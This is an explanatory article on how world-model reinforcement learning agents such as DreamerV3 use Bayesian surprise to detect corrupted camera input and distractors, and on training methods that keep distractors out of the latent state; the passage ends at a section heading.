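# How surprise detection protects learned world models from distractors and unfamiliar noise

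## What world models, distractors and surprise are

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Over many steps, training shifts the agent toward actions that bring more reward. The policy is the part of the agent that turns its current state into an action. Some agents also contain a world model, a learned network that predicts future observations, and often rewards, from past observations and actions. This network lets the agent estimate the consequences of an action without physically trying it, which is the purpose of a world model according to the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*.

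In the agents covered here, the policy chooses actions based on the latent state, a compact description of the situation that the world model maintains, rather than directly on the camera image. Errors in the latent state can therefore cause wrong actions. Glare on a lens or a flickering billboard can introduce such errors, and a car may then brake late or not at all. The world model also makes predictions, and the gap between prediction and observation, which researchers call surprise, tends to widen when something has gone wrong. Researchers have used surprise to detect and discard corrupted inputs, override risky actions, and decide when an agent needs retraining.

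The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with popularising the idea that an agent can learn a compressed model of its environment and train a controller inside it. PlaNet, an agent from the same year, and the later Dreamer series developed the idea for control from pixels. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third generation, DreamerV3, which handled over 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters and collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to collect the diamonds purely from recorded data, as described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). Much of the work on surprise still uses DreamerV3 or its predecessor, DreamerV2, and *Improving Weak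 World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of its type.

### One step of a DreamerV3-style agent

Suppose such an agent is driving a car toward a junction with a traffic light. It keeps a memory $h_{t-1}$, a code $z_{t-1}$ for its observation, and its action $a_{t-1}$ from the previous time step. The equations below follow the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

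1. A recurrent network updates the memory: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The new camera frame plays no part yet. The memory might carry the fact that the light was green a moment ago and that the car is doing 40 km/h.
2. A network called the dynamics predictor reads $h_t$ and outputs the prior, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. This is a probability distribution over the codes that the coming frame could produce.
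3. The frame $x_t$ arrives. An encoder combines it with the memory and outputs the posterior, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, a revised distribution over the same codes. The agent samples its current code $z_t$ from the posterior.
4. The policy reads the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, which together make up the latent state, and samples an action $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$.

The next memory update then uses $z_t$ and $a_t$, and the cycle repeats. DreamerV3 does no lookahead while it drives, whereas PlaNet searched over candidate action sequences at every step and ran its model forward to score them.

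The code $z_t$ is a vector of categorical variables, each with its own distribution over a fixed set of classes. Training determines what these variables encode, so an example in which one variable stands for "the light is red" is a simplification.

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced this arrangement as the recurrent state-space model and explained why the state has two parts. A purely deterministic network can predict only one future, so it is a poor fit for a light that may or may not change, and a planner can easily exploit the network's inaccuracies. With a purely random state, it is hard to carry information reliably over several steps. The model could in principle learn to remember information by setting the variance of some components to zero, but the optimiser may never find that solution. In the PlaNet experiments,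 both parts were crucial to performance.

The same design also lets information about the observation reach the memory and the policy only through the sampled code $z_t$. This makes bad inputs easier to catch, because a corrupted frame can affect the agent's behaviour only through $z_t$, which the agent predicts.

### What training rewards

DreamerV3 learns its world model by minimising a weighted sum of three losses over stored experience:

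$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

The prediction loss is small when a decoder can reconstruct the observation $x_t$ from the latent state and other small networks can recover the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. The remaining losses both contain the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from posterior to prior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as fixed, so the dynamics loss pulls the prior toward the posterior and makes the predictor more accurate, while the representation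 loss pulls the posterior toward the prior and makes the codes easier to predict. The prediction and dynamics losses each have a weight of 1, and the representation loss has a weight of only 0.1. If the pull toward predictability were too strong, the encoder could produce codes that are easy to predict but carry no information about the image. The floor of 1 nat (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) guards against that by switching off both KL losses when the divergence is below that level.

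The reconstruction term does not take relevance into account. A patch of moving leaves counts as much as a pedestrian who covers the same number of pixels and is equally hard to reconstruct. Even so, DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on reconstruction, as Hafner and colleagues found on 14 tasks when they stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state.

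The KL losses also train the model to have low surprise in familiar conditions. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the divergence settled and then steadily fell while a DreamerV2 agent learned MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In DreamerV3, the divergence has no reason to reach zero because that version of the loss has a floor.

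The KL divergence in DreamerV3 has an upper limit, so beyond some point worse noise cannot raise it. After seeing occasional spikes in the KL losses, the DreamerV3 team mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior. With $K$ classes, this keeps every class's prior probability at or above $0.01/K$, so one variable can add at most $\ln(100K)$ nats to the divergence, or about 8.1 nats for 32 classes.

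DreamerV3 trains the policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences generated by the world model. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a stored observation. At each step, the policy picks an action, the recurrent network updates $h$, and the reward predictor supplies the reward. The next code comes from the prior, since there is no image to produce a posterior. The prediction horizon is 16 steps, and a network called the critic estimates the rewards beyond it. Because the policy has been trained extensively on predicted codes, it is plausible to drop a bad frame and continue from the prior for a while. However, the policy has not been trained on latent states unlike those produced by the training data and imagined rollouts.

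### Four kinds of disturbance

The literature uses "noise", "distraction", "anomaly" and "novelty" loosely, and the differences matter for what an agent ought to do. Four cases on the road:

- A distractor is something in the observation that is irrelevant to the task. A video billboard beside the junction plays an advertisement. The billboard is really there and the camera shows it correctly, but it has no bearing on when to brake.
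- Sensor corruption changes the observation and leaves the world alone. Glare whitens the camera frame while the junction stays as it was. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, simulated this kind of fault for a driving agent. Besides glare they used blocked regions of the image, random jumps in brightness or contrast, colour fringing, pixel noise, and lag, where the agent keeps receiving stale frames for several steps.
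- Novelty is a lasting change in how the world looks or behaves. A workshop fits weaker brakes, and from then on every stop takes longer than the model predicts.
- Gradual drift is a change that builds up in steps too small to stand out. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gives the examples of a camera that slowly fogs and a lidar, or laser range sensor, whose calibration slips imperceptibly.

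The billboard and the brakes are part of the world, while glare affects only the view of it. Drift can affect either one. A fogging lens spoils the view, while tyres that wear smooth change how the car behaves. Hong's experiments cover only drift in observations.

An agent that ignores a frame whitened by glare and relies on its model's prediction will probably do well for a moment, because the junction is still roughly where the model predicts. But if the agent ignores evidence that its brakes have weakened, it is relying on predictions that are now wrong. It makes sense to retrain the model when the brakes change, but not on ten seconds of glare, which would teach it nothing useful about driving.

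To the agent, these cases can look alike, since each may appear only as an observation that does not match the prediction. Researchers also draw the boundaries between them differently. Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelty as a sudden, permanent shift that nobody anticipated in training, as opposed to a one-off sensory error, yet one of their examples is noise added to the images of a simulated humanoid, which alters only the view. They also point out that a novelty may stay hidden until the agent has taken several actions. Weak brakes, for example, produce no mismatch on an open road.

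An observation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data the model trained on. Glare and weak brakes may well be OOD, but a distractor need not be. If billboards filled the training streets, the model may have learned to represent them in detail and to represent more important things less well.

### Bayesian surprise

The prior and posterior from the walk-through give the most common definition of surprise in this field. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between them,

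$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big] = \sum_{z} q(z \mid h_t, x_t)\,\ln\frac{q(z \mid h_t, x_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)},$$

and it measures how far the new observation changed the model's belief about the current code, where "belief" means nothing more than a probability distribution. It is zero when the observation changes nothing, and it is never negative.

Take a code with a single variable and two possible values, "green" and "red". The light was green a moment ago, so the prior is (0.9, 0.1). Suppose the next frame is slightly hazy and the posterior comes out at (0.8, 0.2). Then the surprise is

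$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.094 + 0.139 \approx 0.04 \text{ nats.}$$

If the frame instead shows a clear red light, and the posterior is (0.1, 0.9), the surprise is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx -0.220 + 1.978 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats,}$$

about forty times as much. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must have been. The hazy frame needs to be only 2.25 times as likely under "red" as under "green" to produce its posterior, whereas the clear one has to be 81 times as likely. Most of the 1.76 comes from the term in which the posterior puts 0.9 on an outcome to which the prior gave 0.1, and this is typical of the measure. It grows large when an observation moves belief onto something the model had nearly ruled out.

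In that example, the light did turn red, the sensor worked and the world followed its usual rules, so a large surprise does not prove a fault. If glare had washed out the frame and caused the encoder to produce the same posterior by mistake, the surprise would also have been 1.76.

This definition of surprise is older than deep world models. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) proposed measuring surprise by the relative entropy, or KL divergence, from an observer's beliefs before seeing some data to their beliefs afterwards. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2005) reversed the direction to the present form, from posterior to prior, and proposed a unit called the "wow", which corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a model. Both papers sought to separate surprise from improbability. Claude Shannon's information theory scores an observation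 by $-\log P$, so rarer data carry more information, and the static on an untuned television scores extremely high. Baldi argued that static surprises a viewer when it first appears, but within seconds the viewer expects random pixels. The viewer's beliefs then stop changing, and the surprise falls to zero even though each frame remains extremely improbable.

An outlier can fail to surprise for a related reason. If a strange frame is one in a million under "green" and also one in a million under "red", it leaves the prior of (0.9, 0.1) where it was, and the Bayesian surprise is zero. For Itti and Baldi this was a virtue, since such a frame says nothing about which hypothesis is right. For someone trying to catch a broken camera it is less clearly a virtue. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* writes out the accounting for an observation $o$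 and hidden state $s$:

$$-\ln p(o) = \mathrm{KL}[\,p(s \mid o)\,\|\,p(s)\,] - \big\langle \ln p(o \mid s) \big\rangle_{p(s \mid o)}.$$

The improbability of an observation splits into the change in belief it causes and a remainder, which is large when even the updated belief explains the observation poorly. The one-in-a-million frame doesn't change the belief, so all of its improbability is in the remainder. In DreamerV3's world-model loss, the KL terms correspond to the change in belief and the reconstruction term corresponds to the remainder. Other surprise scores also use the reconstruction term.

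Surprise in world models differs from Itti and Baldi's earlier version in two ways. First, Itti and Baldi defined surprise over an observer's hypotheses about how the world works, and their observer keeps learning. In a DreamerV3-style agent, the distributions are over the current code, and the network's weights normally stay fixed at deployment. Only the memory $h$ can adjust, so persistent static may keep producing high surprise long after a learning observer would have come to expect it. Second, the posterior comes from an encoder trained to approximate the exact result of Bayes' rule, and nothing guarantees a sensible output on an image unlike its training data.

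The use of surprise has also changed, almost to the opposite. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% for places where all four viewers of a clip looked at once. Surprising things presumably draw people's gaze because they are often worth knowing about. Robustness methods for world models, however, tend to treat surprising input as unreliable. Either approach can be right, depending on the frame, because the surprise may come from a red light or a broken camera, and a single divergence value is not enough to tell them apart.

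### Predictions the agent already makes

Surprise is an attractive safeguard because a trained agent already has most of what the check needs. A DreamerV3-style agent computes the memory $h_t$ and the posterior at every step in order to act. It also has a dynamics predictor, which it needed for imagination but doesn't need for choosing actions. Zollicoffer and colleagues remark that many of a world model's learned predictors are "rarely used at inference time". Running the dynamics predictor, a small network, on $h_t$ gives the prior, and comparing the prior with the posterior takes only a short sum. The check needs no second model or labelled examples of faults, although somebody still has to decide how much surprise is too much.

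The idea of watching a model's errors for signs of change long predates DreamerV3. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, trace it to Silva and colleagues, who in 2006 used errors in predicted states and rewards to detect changes in an agent's environment and react to them. Yet Hong describes self-monitoring as an underexplored use of world models.

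Zollicoffer and colleagues tested whether the latent divergence, their measure of surprise, responds to sensor corruption. They injected noise of increasing intensity into CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks that also count safety violations, and sampled 15,000 steps at each intensity. Surprise rose with noise intensity in all the environments they tested, and they built their rejection method, WISER, on that relationship. The result shows that an agent can get information about the state of its sensors with almost no extra computation. However, a trend across thousands of steps is weaker than what a car needs, because a car has to judge the current frame.

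## How a corrupted observation becomes a wrong action

Suppose the light at the junction has turned red and the car is already braking. The agent's memory reflects this, so the prior for the simplified one-variable code is 0.05 for "green" and 0.95 for "red". Then glare washes out a single frame, and the encoder outputs a posterior of (0.9, 0.1). The surprise is about 2.4 nats, more than in either of the earlier examples, but a standard DreamerV3 agent ignores this value when choosing an action. It samples "green" nine times out of ten, and when it does, the policy releases the brake.

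*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from observation to harm into six stages: observation, state and memory, imagined dynamics, planning, action, and feedback. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle, but its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The model therefore predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. DreamerV3 skips imagination and planning at deployment, so in the car the glare passes through fewer stages before it affects braking.

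### From the frame to the latent state

DreamerV3 has some built-in tolerance for unpredictable input, but this tolerance takes effect too late to help here. *StarWM* (2026) points out that the encoder first compresses the whole 64 × 64 image into one vector, which mixes the relevant parts of the scene with the background. Later components can only try to filter the background out of that vector. Training on clear images also does little to teach the encoder to output an uncertain posterior for a washed-out image.

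The reconstruction loss makes this worse because it doesn't account for relevance, but removing it doesn't solve the problem. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model, learns without reconstructing images, but it still encodes the corrupted pixels, as *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) notes.

### How the error outlasts the frame

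At the next step, the code "green" and the action "release the brake" feed into the new memory. Suppose the new prior is (0.6, 0.4). The glare has gone, and the camera shows a clear red light, which gives a posterior of (0.05, 0.95). The surprise is now about 0.7 nats even though this frame is clean. With an uncontaminated memory, it would have been close to zero. The encoder also takes the memory as input, so a wrong memory can bias how it encodes a clean image.

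*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) identifies this recurrence as the way a visual disturbance spreads through DreamerV3 over time. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of deliberate attacks on world models, warns that drift in the memory can last beyond the attacked frame and corrupt later updates.

How long the damage lasts seems to depend heavily on whether fresh frames keep arriving. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) traced sensing faults through planners that read a short history of frames. Random frame loss clearly changed the encoded representation (0.463 on the paper's normalised scale), but the effect at the next stage was only 0.045, and the plan that ranked first with clean input usually still ranked first. The freshness of the latest observation was important, and restoring a recent frame moved the planners' decisions part of the way back toward the clean ones. However, this test changed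 the frame history while holding the physical state fixed, so it does not show that a robot already off course would recover.

Once the car has released its brake, it is closer to the junction and moving faster than it should be. A competent policy seldom gets into that position, so the training data may contain few images of it, and the encoder and dynamics predictor become less reliable when the car most depends on them. Even if a clean frame then corrects the agent's belief about the light, the car has less distance left in which to stop.

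### When the agent plans ahead

Like PlaNet, TD-MPC2 uses its model to score many candidate action sequences before it acts. Every candidate starts from the same latent state, so one corrupted frame affects all of them. Each predicted step also takes the previous step's output as input, so errors can compound.

Let $e_k$ be the distance between the imagined and true latent states after $k$ steps. Suppose the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and its transition function stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$. Then

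$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon.$$

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the total error from the model's own predictions stays bounded when $L<1$, grows at most linearly when $L=1$, and has a bound that grows geometrically when $L>1$, where $L$ is the most that one step can multiply an existing error. A corrupted starting state with error $e_0$ adds up to $L^k e_0$ after $k$ steps. Over 16 steps, this initial error shrinks to at most 19% of its size if $L=0.9$, but can grow to 4.6 times its size if $L=1.1$. These are worst cases, and a real rollout may do much better.

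A corrupted observation does not always lead to a wrong action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) measured compounding error in 18 setups. In 16 of them, the error exploded when the networks lacked layer normalisation, which rescales internal activations. Adding layer normalisation consistently prevented this. Without it, models trained on random behaviour stayed stable when rolled out on random actions, but their errors exploded on more skilled action sequences, so a model can look stable because the test resembles its training data.

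Even a large error is harmless if it leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. Suppose braking is worth 10.0 and coasting is worth 9.9. If the model overestimates both by 5, the planner still brakes, but if it overestimates only coasting by 0.2, the planner coasts. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate predictions of observed futures, whereas planning requires comparing the consequences of candidate plans correctly, and most of those plans are never carried out. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the choice of action, and that the largest possible one can leave the estimated value of every policy exactly right. They propose changing behaviour only when the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the errors relevant to that comparison.

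Search also tends to favour overestimates, so a planner that compares hundreds of candidates is likely to select some because the model overrates them. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how optimisation concentrates on action sequences for which the learned error happens to be favourable, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives the established name for this, "hallucinating value".

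Park and colleagues argue that all this makes world-model agents structurally more fragile than agents without a model, where a bad encoding affects only a single-step prediction. Their scores support this only in part. They trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. TD-MPC2 had the lowest mean return on both suites, with 599 on Control Suite and 40 on Robosuite. But DrQ-v2, which has no world model, scored only slightly higher, at 626 and 41, and DreamerV3, which has a model but does not plan at deployment, scored higher than either agent, at 635 and 64.

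In an experiment with a modified TD-MPC2 on two Robosuite tasks, removing the loss that keeps encodings consistent across altered images reduced performance to 88% of the full method's score. Removing the loss that keeps predictions consistent reduced it to 46%. So at least in this planner, much of the damage seems to happen after encoding.

### Small visual changes on Push-T

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested several planners on Push-T, a two-dimensional task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block toward a target. LeWorldModel (LeWM) and PLDM learn their encoder and predictor together, while DINO-WM adds a learned predictor to a frozen, pretrained image encoder. The planner received a start image and a goal image from the same recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart, then refined 300 candidate action sequences over 30 rounds.

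On expert data like that used in training, LeWM reached the goal in 94% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. TD-MPC2, trained only on the recorded data, reached it in only 12%, even with uncorrupted images. Its actions quickly took it outside the range of states in the expert data, and Maes and colleagues conjecture that unfamiliar actions made its predictor inaccurate.

The visual tests used starts and goals from trajectories of a random policy. This alone cut success to about 51% for LeWM and PLDM and 20% for DINO-WM, so those rates are the right baselines for the figures below.

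| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Agent colour | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Block colour | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Background colour | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Agent size | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Block size | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Agent shape | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Block shape | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Changing the background colour doesn't alter the physics or the goal, yet it cut LeWM's and PLDM's successes by almost nine tenths. LeWM still performed well on backgrounds close to the original white and on green ones, perhaps because the target is green, but its performance collapsed on most reds, blues and purples. Changing the agent's shape, by contrast, did not reduce PLDM's success. DINO-WM appears less affected by colour changes, but it succeeded much less often than the other two before the change.

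Maes and colleagues also added increasing numbers of solid squares to the image. A few squares had little effect on any of the models, but performance fell rapidly as more were added, which they describe as a quadratic decay. The squares appear at random positions and can cover the scene, so this test mixes distraction with occlusion.

Two features of the setup limit how far these results apply to a car in glare. The changes to colour, size and shape lasted for the whole episode, so the model never received a clean frame that could correct its latent state. The planner also carried out all 25 steps of a plan before using a new image, in episodes capped at 50 steps, so a single misread image could determine the actions for half of the episode. An agent that uses every frame has more chances to recover from a brief fault.

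### Why prediction error did not separate success from failure

The same study found a result that complicates using surprise as a safety signal. Maes and colleagues ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert training data, held-out expert data, random-policy data, and random-policy data with all the visual and physical variations at once. For each trajectory, they compared the model's prediction error with whether the plan worked. The error distributions for successes and failures largely overlapped for both LeWM and PLDM, even in the most altered setting.

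This result undermines the use of error size to judge whether a particular plan will succeed. Surprise could still help detect changed conditions, because prediction errors did rise as the settings moved further from the training data. The study also used one squared-error score per trajectory, which can hide a brief spike that a frame-by-frame detector would catch. Maes and colleagues did not test Bayesian surprise, which is a different quantity.

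A low prediction error is more worrying than a high one, because the model can still be wrong about the world. If the encoder misreads the start of an episode and every later frame in the same way, the predictions can match the encoded observations even though both are wrong. *VPFlow* (2026) reports an extreme example from training. Training a planner's model to predict its own next latent state, instead of the value of the outcome, cut the prediction error by between one and eight orders of magnitude. Success improved on none of the four datasets, and it fell from 79.2% to zero on one, where the encoder had learned a representation that was trivial to predict but useless for reaching the goal.

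Some failures involve no prediction error. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, and planning still failed when the target lay beyond the end of the imagined rollout. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses a version of LeWM that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Of that model's three saved versions, the one with the worst one-step accuracy was the best at long-range planning. Even a perfect surprise detector would have detected nothing in the simulator case, so an agent needs a separate way to check whether its plans work.

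### Where imagined rollouts go wrong

Surprise also cannot be measured until the next observation arrives, but a planner would benefit from knowing that a rollout is unreliable before acting on it. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for early signs of unreliable rollouts. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks and studied its "hallucinations", predictions that look plausible but differ from what really happens.

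Hallucinations in world models can be grouped into three types. In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, given a new maze, the model may reconstruct the agent and goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from its training data. The dynamics model then plans using the wrong layout. In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. In scene-diverging hallucination, physically implausible events occur during a rollout, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play after a point.

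Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs, each divided by the amount of motion in the scene:

- The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the result has moved.
- Flow instability measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of the model's iterative denoising process.
- Inter-seed variance is the spread among predictions that start from different random noise.

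On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, all three had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality, measured as the gain in image accuracy over repeating the last frame. That is far stronger than the relationship on Push-T, but rollout quality only measures the accuracy of the predicted video, and a plan can fail even when the video is right.

They also used AUROC to measure how well the signs identified tasks with a given type of failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. The signs scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. However, the amount of scene motion alone scored 0.927 on diverging scenes, slightly above the round-trip residual's 0.919. Identifying a task with failures is also easier than identifying the moment a rollout goes wrong.

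Hansen and Wang attribute all three types mainly to gaps in the training data. In the four tasks they mapped, round-trip residuals were highest in rarely visited states, especially near the edges of the explored region. Sampling the training data evenly across tasks, instead of across frames, improved rollout quality by 0.88 decibels and reduced all three warning signs. However, a nearest-neighbour distance, which should measure unfamiliarity fairly directly, scored only 0.731 on diverging scenes, which fits this explanation less well. The study used simulated tasks without realistic sensor noise, so it doesn't establish that these signs would respond to glare.

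On ten entirely new tasks, the encoder was the bottleneck. The original model's rollouts were 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Fine-tuning only the dynamics model, on 50 random-policy trajectories per task, still left them 11.3 decibels worse. When Hansen and Wang also fine-tuned the encoder and decoder on the same data, the rollouts became 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

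## Training a world model to ignore distractors

If the encoder is the bottleneck, as it was on Hansen and Wang's new tasks, one defence that comes before any detector is to train the encoder to keep the billboard out of the latent state. If that works, surprise should also become more informative, because a billboard that leaves no trace in the latent state cannot raise Bayesian surprise.

### Why a predictable distractor can be worse than noise

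Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, describe a drawback of training a model to reconstruct every pixel, relevant or not. A network has limited capacity, so when the task is driving, whatever it uses for the leaves on nearby trees is unavailable for traffic. The loss can therefore favour a model that predicts images well over one that would support better driving, a problem known as objective mismatch.

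Random noise on the billboard would do limited damage compared with a looping advertisement. To reproduce static, the code would have to carry new information at every frame. The prior could not predict that information, so DreamerV3's KL losses would penalise it. But once the memory can follow a looping advertisement, the prior predicts the next image. The KL losses stay low and the reconstruction loss falls, so training encourages the model to represent the advertisement in detail. Surprise would also be low, because the model predicts the advertisement well, so it would not help detect the distractor.

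In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) built a test for this case called Reafferent Control. A simulated robot moves in front of a 16 × 16 grid of randomly coloured cells. The background switches among 2,500 such grids, depending only on the elapsed time (625 values) and the agent's previous action (sorted into four bins). It is intricate and useless for the task, but the agent can predict it completely.

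On Cheetah Run, where the robot is a running cheetah, DreamerV3's return fell from 521 with the plain background to 158 with the coloured grid. Three world-model agents designed to resist distractors lost even more: Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) fell from 774 to 200, DreamerPro from 908 to 40, and Denoised MDP from 763 to 7. DreamerV3 reproduced the grid accurately but blurred the cheetah or replaced it with background. The return of DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, fell less, from 736 to 565. DrQ-v2 trains its encoder together with its policy and does not reconstruct images.

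### Hybrid RSSM

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, took the decoder out of DreamerV3. Deleting the reconstruction loss and changing nothing else gives poor results, so their model, Hybrid RSSM, puts two other losses in its place. Training works as follows:

1. Take a sequence of frames and blank out half of it at random, in blocks of 10 × 10 pixels that last four frames.
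2. Encode the masked sequence with the network in training, and the full sequence with a slowly updated copy of that network. Both use the same memory.
3. Penalise the difference between the two resulting latent states. The model has to fill in the missing content, but only in latent space and never as pixels.
4. Apply a bisimulation loss, which sets how far apart different situations should lie.
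5. Train the dynamics, reward and continuation predictors much as in DreamerV3.

Bisimulation comes from the theory of decision processes. It treats two states as equivalent if they yield the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Hybrid RSSM uses a graded version, in which the distance $d$ between two latent states should satisfy

$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, d(s_{i+1}, s_{j+1}),$$

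where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Take two views of the junction that differ only in the advertisement. The rewards are equal and the successors are equivalent, so the target distance is zero and the loss pulls the two states together. Now suppose the views differ in the colour of the light. The car may earn the same reward in both at this step, but if the successors lie 0.5 apart and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 0.45. The loss therefore keeps red and green apart even before the difference affects the reward.

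Sun and colleagues argue that neither loss is enough alone. A random mask can cover the traffic light as easily as the billboard, and the bisimulation loss can be low even when a state still contains noise. In their numerical example, two states each have five numbers, the last two of which are irrelevant. The two sides of the bisimulation equation differ by 0.0010 with the irrelevant numbers and by 0.0026 without them, so the version with noise fits slightly better.

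The tests used six DeepMind Control tasks with greyscale videos behind the robot, and two tasks from Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of images of real homes. Hybrid RSSM beat most of the other agents on the video tasks. It scored slightly below two of them on the task of swinging up a pole, perhaps because the masks often hid the thin pole. On ManiSkill's Turn Faucet, it scored 278 against DreamerV3's 138, and on Lift Cube 284, about level with TIA.

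Hybrid RSSM's advantage on ManiSkill has not held up. Freed and colleagues ran a DreamerV3 of about 10 million parameters on the same two tasks. It scored 607 on Lift Cube and 851 on Turn Faucet, far above Hybrid RSSM's published scores. Sun and colleagues had used an unofficial implementation of DreamerV3, which may explain part of the gap. Hybrid RSSM's lead with moving distractors seems real. In Freed and colleagues' tests on the Distracting Control Suite, which varies the background video, the robot's colour and the camera angle, Hybrid RSSM averaged 599 and DreamerV3 averaged 277.

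Dropping the decoder has a cost for monitoring, since an agent without one cannot use reconstruction error as a surprise score.

### Policy-Shaped Prediction

Hutson and colleagues kept DreamerV3's decoder and changed how much each pixel counts. Their method, Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), adds these steps to training:

1. Compute the gradient of the policy's action with respect to every pixel, which measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would alter the action.
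2. Divide the image into objects with the Segment Anything Model, a pretrained segmentation network, and give every pixel the average absolute gradient of its object. Raw pixel gradients are too noisy to use directly.
3. Rescale these weights to average 1, then mix them with a uniform weight in the ratio 90 to 10.
4. Multiply the reconstruction loss at each pixel by its weight.
5. Train a small network to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, and update the encoder so that this prediction gets worse. The memory already receives the action directly, so the encoder need not extract it from the image.

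Suppose the cheetah covers 5% of the image and the policy responds only to it. Each cheetah pixel then gets a weight of 18.1 and each background pixel 0.1, which raises the cheetah's share of the total weight from 5% to about 90%. The uniform 0.1 included in every pixel's weight matters early in training, when the policy is poor and its gradients are almost random. Without it, a bad policy and a bad world model can prevent each other from improving.

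On the Reafferent version of Cheetah Run, PSP scored 383 and DreamerV3 scored 158. On the harder Hopper Stand, PSP averaged 129 and DreamerV3 averaged 5, but only one of PSP's three runs succeeded. None of the twelve runs by the other world-model agents did. With ordinary videos in the background, PSP beat DreamerV3 on both tasks, though TIA did better than PSP on Cheetah Run and DreamerPro did better on Hopper Stand. PSP did not reduce performance with plain backgrounds.

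The ablations suggest that most of the Reafferent gain comes from the adversarial term in step 5, which raised the score to 324 without any pixel weighting, about three quarters of the total gain. This term removes information about the previous action, which helps choose the background in this test, so the benchmark suits the method unusually well. Each figure comes from only three runs. DrQ-v2, which has no world model, still beat PSP with a score of 565, so it remained the better choice on this task.

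### Newer Dreamer variants without reconstruction

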